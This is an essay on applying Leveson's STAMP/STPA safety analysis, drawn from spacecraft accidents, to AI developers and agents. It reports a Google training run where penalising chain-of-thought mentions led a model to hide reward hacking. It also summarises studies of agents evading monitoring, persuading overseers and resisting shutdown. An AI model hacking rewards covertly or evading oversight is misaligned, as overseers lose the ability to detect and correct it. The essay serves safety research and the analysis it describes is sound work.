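Google has described a comparable mistake of its own. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally applied to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A model penalised for mentioning shortcuts may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

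Cheng (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (scoring well by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task) rose by 26 per cent, while words about hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

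Neither Google nor Leveson compares Google's error with Titan's filter constant, but in both cases people set up a process wrongly and it then ran exactly as configured. Titan's error produced an impossible reading that should have alarmed anyone who understood it, whereas Google's made the model look better behaved to anyone reading only its reasoning. It took a separate measure of the hacking itself to show the opposite. Without that measure, even a company with plenty of attentive staff could miss such an error.

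The consequences also differed. The Air Force lost the use of a satellite, while Google lost nothing comparable. Google chose to publish what it had learned, and now cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. To judge how well Google's organisation worked, we would also want to know who noticed the mistake and how long it had been there, but the passage Cheng quotes covers only the effects.

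Other developers depend on the same safeguard. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes the ability to monitor its models as a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments a developer makes that a system is safe enough. So far the company has relied partly on reading the models' reasoning, which the study concludes will become harder as models grow more intelligent. Publishing this result suggests that the company does not ignore unwelcome evidence, but it would become complacent if it kept relying on the safeguard to the same degree.

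Developers can also miss a risk because nobody has thought to measure it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist. Similarly, Titan's risk analysts considered only problems from previous launches, and rated the preparation of constants as low risk because it had never caused trouble.

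### Evidence of caution

Companies have varied in what they publish about safety. In 2025 Google released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, *Fortune*). The Argon report gives outsiders more to examine, with more than 90 pages that include sections on independent external testing. Leveson would still want to know who acted on the findings, because she had seen quality assurance on Titan reduced to counting signatures. Outsiders have also run their own investigations, such as the independent inquiry into the behaviour of OpenAI's agents that the evaluation organisation METR published in August 2026.

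Some leaders of AI companies do not sound complacent about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that nobody is prepared for AI more intelligent than people and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling if necessary. By Leveson's standard, such statements are weaker evidence against complacency than a decision that requires the company to give something up.

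In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Anthropic was acting unilaterally. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas a complacent organisation in Leveson's sense keeps to its schedule until something goes wrong.

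It is only one decision, and some evidence points the other way. Cheng observed earlier that month that Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap had no goal for alignment. The roadmap covers only some of the company's priorities, so the omission does not prove neglect, but it makes progress harder for outsiders to check. Staffing would be better evidence than the decision or the roadmap. The Titan office cut its software monitoring over five years in which nothing seemed wrong, and an AI developer's spending on checks would be most informative after a similar period without a serious accident.

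## What has Leveson's method found when applied to AI?

Leveson studied the five spacecraft accidents as part of a project to evaluate accident models, the theories of how accidents happen that investigators and engineers rely on. In the usual model, an accident is a chain of failures, each causing the next. Leveson argued that this model suits accidents in which a part breaks, but not those in which every part works as specified. She proposed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) instead, and used the Titan loss to illustrate it.

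STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. It sends commands to whatever it controls, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a *process model*, which represents the current state of what it controls. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong. *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, a set of slides by Leveson, gives the example of an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw. The plane's software was designed to block the thrust reversers, which slow a plane on the runway, while the plane was in the air. After the plane touched down, the software still registered it as flying, partly because the wheels were skidding on water. The pilots therefore could not use the reversers, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. Mars Polar Lander probably had the opposite fault, with software that registered a landing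 while the spacecraft was still in the air.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out the model at length. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the hazard-analysis method that goes with it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). AI researchers mostly cite these two works, so the spacecraft review has reached them indirectly.

### Seven lessons for AI

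*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from the book to AI. Five are about how people explain accidents and run organisations. Accidents involve a whole organisation and its surroundings, so a chain of events cannot describe them adequately. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. Operators make mistakes because of the conditions they work in. Systems drift towards higher risk unless someone watches for it. Blame gets in the way of learning from accidents.

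The other two lessons are close to what Leveson found in 2004. One is that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe's example is a model that predicts where crime will happen. Even if its developers adjust it until its predictions pass a statistical test of fairness, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there. Those arrests become training data for the next version, whose predictions lead to more patrols on the same streets. The developers could not find this loop by testing the model alone.

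Dobbe's other lesson concerns Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Software designers face no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so they can keep adding features until nobody understands the result. Leveson had complained of this in 2004, when she found that four of the five spacecraft ran software functions they did not need, or did not need at that moment. She also warned that software is easy to change but hard to change correctly, as the Mars Climate Orbiter programmers found when they replaced the thruster equation.

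Dobbe considers large language models a prime example because they are so complex and flexible that developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. He calls them "unsafe by design", which seems too strong because he cites known harms but does not analyse the hazards of any particular product. The lesson also includes Leveson's claim that fixing coding errors does little for safety, which applies poorly to AI components that are themselves unreliable.

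### How STPA works

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) divides the method into four steps, which Mars Polar Lander can illustrate. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as the destruction of the lander, and which hazards could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, in which the flight software commands the engines while the radar and the leg sensors send feedback. Third, they consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe.

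| How a command can be unsafe | The engine shutdown command on Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The engines keep firing after touchdown and the lander may tip over |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The engines stop while the lander is still in the air |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The engines stop more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown and the lander may tip over |
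| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single shutdown command, but the engines could brake for too short a time |

In the fourth step the analysts work out why each unsafe command might occur, and write requirements to prevent it.

The wording of a hazard matters because analysts write each constraint as the opposite of a hazard. JPL's only software hazard, "Flight software fails to execute properly", becomes "the flight software must execute properly". An engineer can check this only against the written requirements. The written requirements omitted the jolt from the unfolding legs, so the faulty software would have passed the check.

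An engineer can turn Leveson's wording, "Software prematurely shuts down the descent engines", into the rule that the software must not shut down the engines before the lander is on the ground, and then ask what might make the software break that rule. One possible cause is a false touchdown signal. The software could wait for a longer signal, but the false ones typically lasted up to 33 milliseconds, and waiting that long would use up two-thirds of the 50 milliseconds allowed. A better design constraint is that the software must discard any touchdown reading from before the final approach.

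According to lecture slides from MIT (2009), the system requirements said that the lander should not use touchdown data until it was 12 m above the surface, but the software requirements left this out. Even the 12 m rule would not have been enough, because the false reading was already in memory and would have stopped the engines at 12 m. The constraint has to cover when the software takes a reading as well as when it uses one.

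Leveson's wording would not necessarily have saved the lander. She notes that JPL's list included "Premature shutdown of the descent engines", though not as a software hazard. So at least after the loss, JPL's engineers knew of the danger and had only failed to connect it to the software. She also reports that apparently nobody at the reviews of the engine software knew that the sensors could give false signals. STPA would have prompted the reviewers to ask about false signals, but they would still have needed someone in the room who had seen the leg tests to answer.

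### Medical and creative tools

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems: a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each, covering stages from data collection to everyday use. They used published research and talks with developers. For the image generators, they also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

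Some of the hazards the researchers found were ordinary malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin. Others came from decisions made long before anyone used the system. The sepsis model is meant to alert doctors before they suspect an infection, but the team preparing its data could choose clinical measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. The model might then score well on old records and still give no early warning. The researchers also found that people who build image generators often have no way to report problems to the people who collected the data.

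Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA needed only a few changes to work for AI, and they wrote a guide for analysts with no safety training. They argue that tools that check a dataset or a model on its own miss hazards like these. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it by having a second team examine the same three systems with another method. They also took some hazards from existing research on AI ethics, so the findings are not due to STPA alone.

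### AI agents inside a developer

Later studies have looked at *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied Leveson's method to a published safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI developer. Mylius concluded that the method can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

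In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) catalogued causes of loss of control that analysts can use as prompts. They took a simple loop, in which people supervise a process that contains an AI, and asked how each part could go wrong once the AI was in use. For example, the supervisors may hesitate to switch the AI off because they have come to depend on it, or it may work too fast for them to follow. The AI may also have goals of its own and obey a shutdown command only when doing so does not conflict with those goals. The researchers tried the catalogue on the example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

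The most detailed results come from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used public documents to describe a typical AI developer whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They assumed the company already had reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, restricted access and human review of code, and analysed it with STPA and two related methods.

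With STPA they found, for example, that safety staff might shut down an agent too late to prevent harm, because the warning reached them late or the company's procedure for deciding took too long. This can happen without any component failing. Carlucci and colleagues mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent making one change a minute would make 30 changes.

They used another method, STECA, to look for gaps in what developers have published about their safety arrangements, and found about 50. The documents named no person or team responsible for four duties, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model's use. They named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could cut it back. The Titan accident board similarly could not find anyone in charge of the whole software process. The comparison is only partial, because a developer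 may have assigned these duties without saying so publicly.

The third method, FRAM, is for studying how a system can become unsafe through ordinary variation in people's work. Carlucci and colleagues used it to describe four patterns:

- Staff gradually relax several safeguards at once, for instance by granting exceptions and removing alerts that have never caught anything. The safeguards may then all miss the same problem.
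- The company upgrades the agent overnight but keeps monitors that it had tuned to the old model, much as Ariane 5 kept software designed for Ariane 4's trajectory.
- Code and tests written by the agent become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation of its code first, and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation.

Tests of a model's abilities or tendencies would not reveal these patterns, because the patterns depend on how the company works. But a good security review or management audit might also notice that nobody has the job of pausing a model, and the study does not compare STPA with either. To their credit, Carlucci and colleagues report two further patterns that they dropped, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality control.

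### Has anyone checked the predictions?

None of these studies tests its predictions against real AI incidents. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice, because doing so would require records that only developers have. They also chose not to rank the hazards because they lacked data on how often each might happen. They used a language model to suggest possible causes, and they accept that other analysts would have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. They argue that the method still puts each judgement on record, so that others can challenge it.

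Some evidence for STPA comes from outside AI. Leveson describes a US defence programme whose analysts used it before the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in widely used network software. According to her slides, the analysts had found weaknesses that the attackers later exploited elsewhere, and the programme was protected. In a pilot that Mylius cites, Google applied STPA to the reliability of its conventional services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and knowing about them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Both cases are encouraging, but Thomas, who helped to develop STPA, is one of the three people credited with the defence example, and the Google figure is a judgement made after the incidents.

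Leveson goes much further. She writes that STPA has been compared with traditional methods hundreds of times, in laboratories and in industry, and that "All show STPA is better". She adds that STPA took far less effort wherever anyone measured this. This many results deserve some weight, but much of the evidence is reported by the method's developers, and it would be surprising if any method won every fair comparison. The comparisons also tend to count how many dangerous scenarios or design flaws each method finds, which favours whichever method produces the longer list unless someone also counts the entries that turn out not to matter.

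An AI developer could run a more convincing test. Before releasing a new agent, it could have one team list hazards using STPA and another list them using its normal process, seal both lists, and compare them with its incident log a year later.

### Can the method handle an AI that acts on its overseers?

An STPA diagram usually shows commands going down and feedback coming up. This works for a rocket engine, which cannot influence the engineers above it. But an AI system can act on the people and institutions that are supposed to constrain it. It might persuade a supervisor that a warning is false, or help write the tests the company uses to decide whether to release it.

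Analysts can deal with part of this by adding the AI's influence to the diagram and asking how it could be unsafe. For example, an agent's code can become the standard for its later work without the agent intending anything. Barrett and colleagues point out that STPA already covers organisations, where a chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does and who may be deceptive. They accept that an AI may differ in its speed and in the scale on which it can deceive.

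An AI that deliberately evades its safeguards is harder to analyse. Carlucci and colleagues note that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, which would be false of an agent that changed its behaviour to avoid monitoring. STPA does not make that assumption, but its users can examine only the ways around the safeguards that they think of, and a capable AI might find another.

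It may also be impossible to control a sufficiently advanced AI, in which case a diagram of its controls would describe something that cannot exist. Barrett and colleagues reply that drawing the diagram could still help, because designers who cannot find a working set of controls have a good reason not to build the system. That is a sensible use of the method, as long as the company is willing to accept that conclusion. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that STPA can give an AI the right goals, and they leave open whether their catalogue would work for AI more capable than people.

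Their catalogue also leaves out multi-agent systems and systems that modify themselves. Leaving out multi-agent systems already matters, because the developer that Carlucci and colleagues describe uses one AI to review code that another has written.
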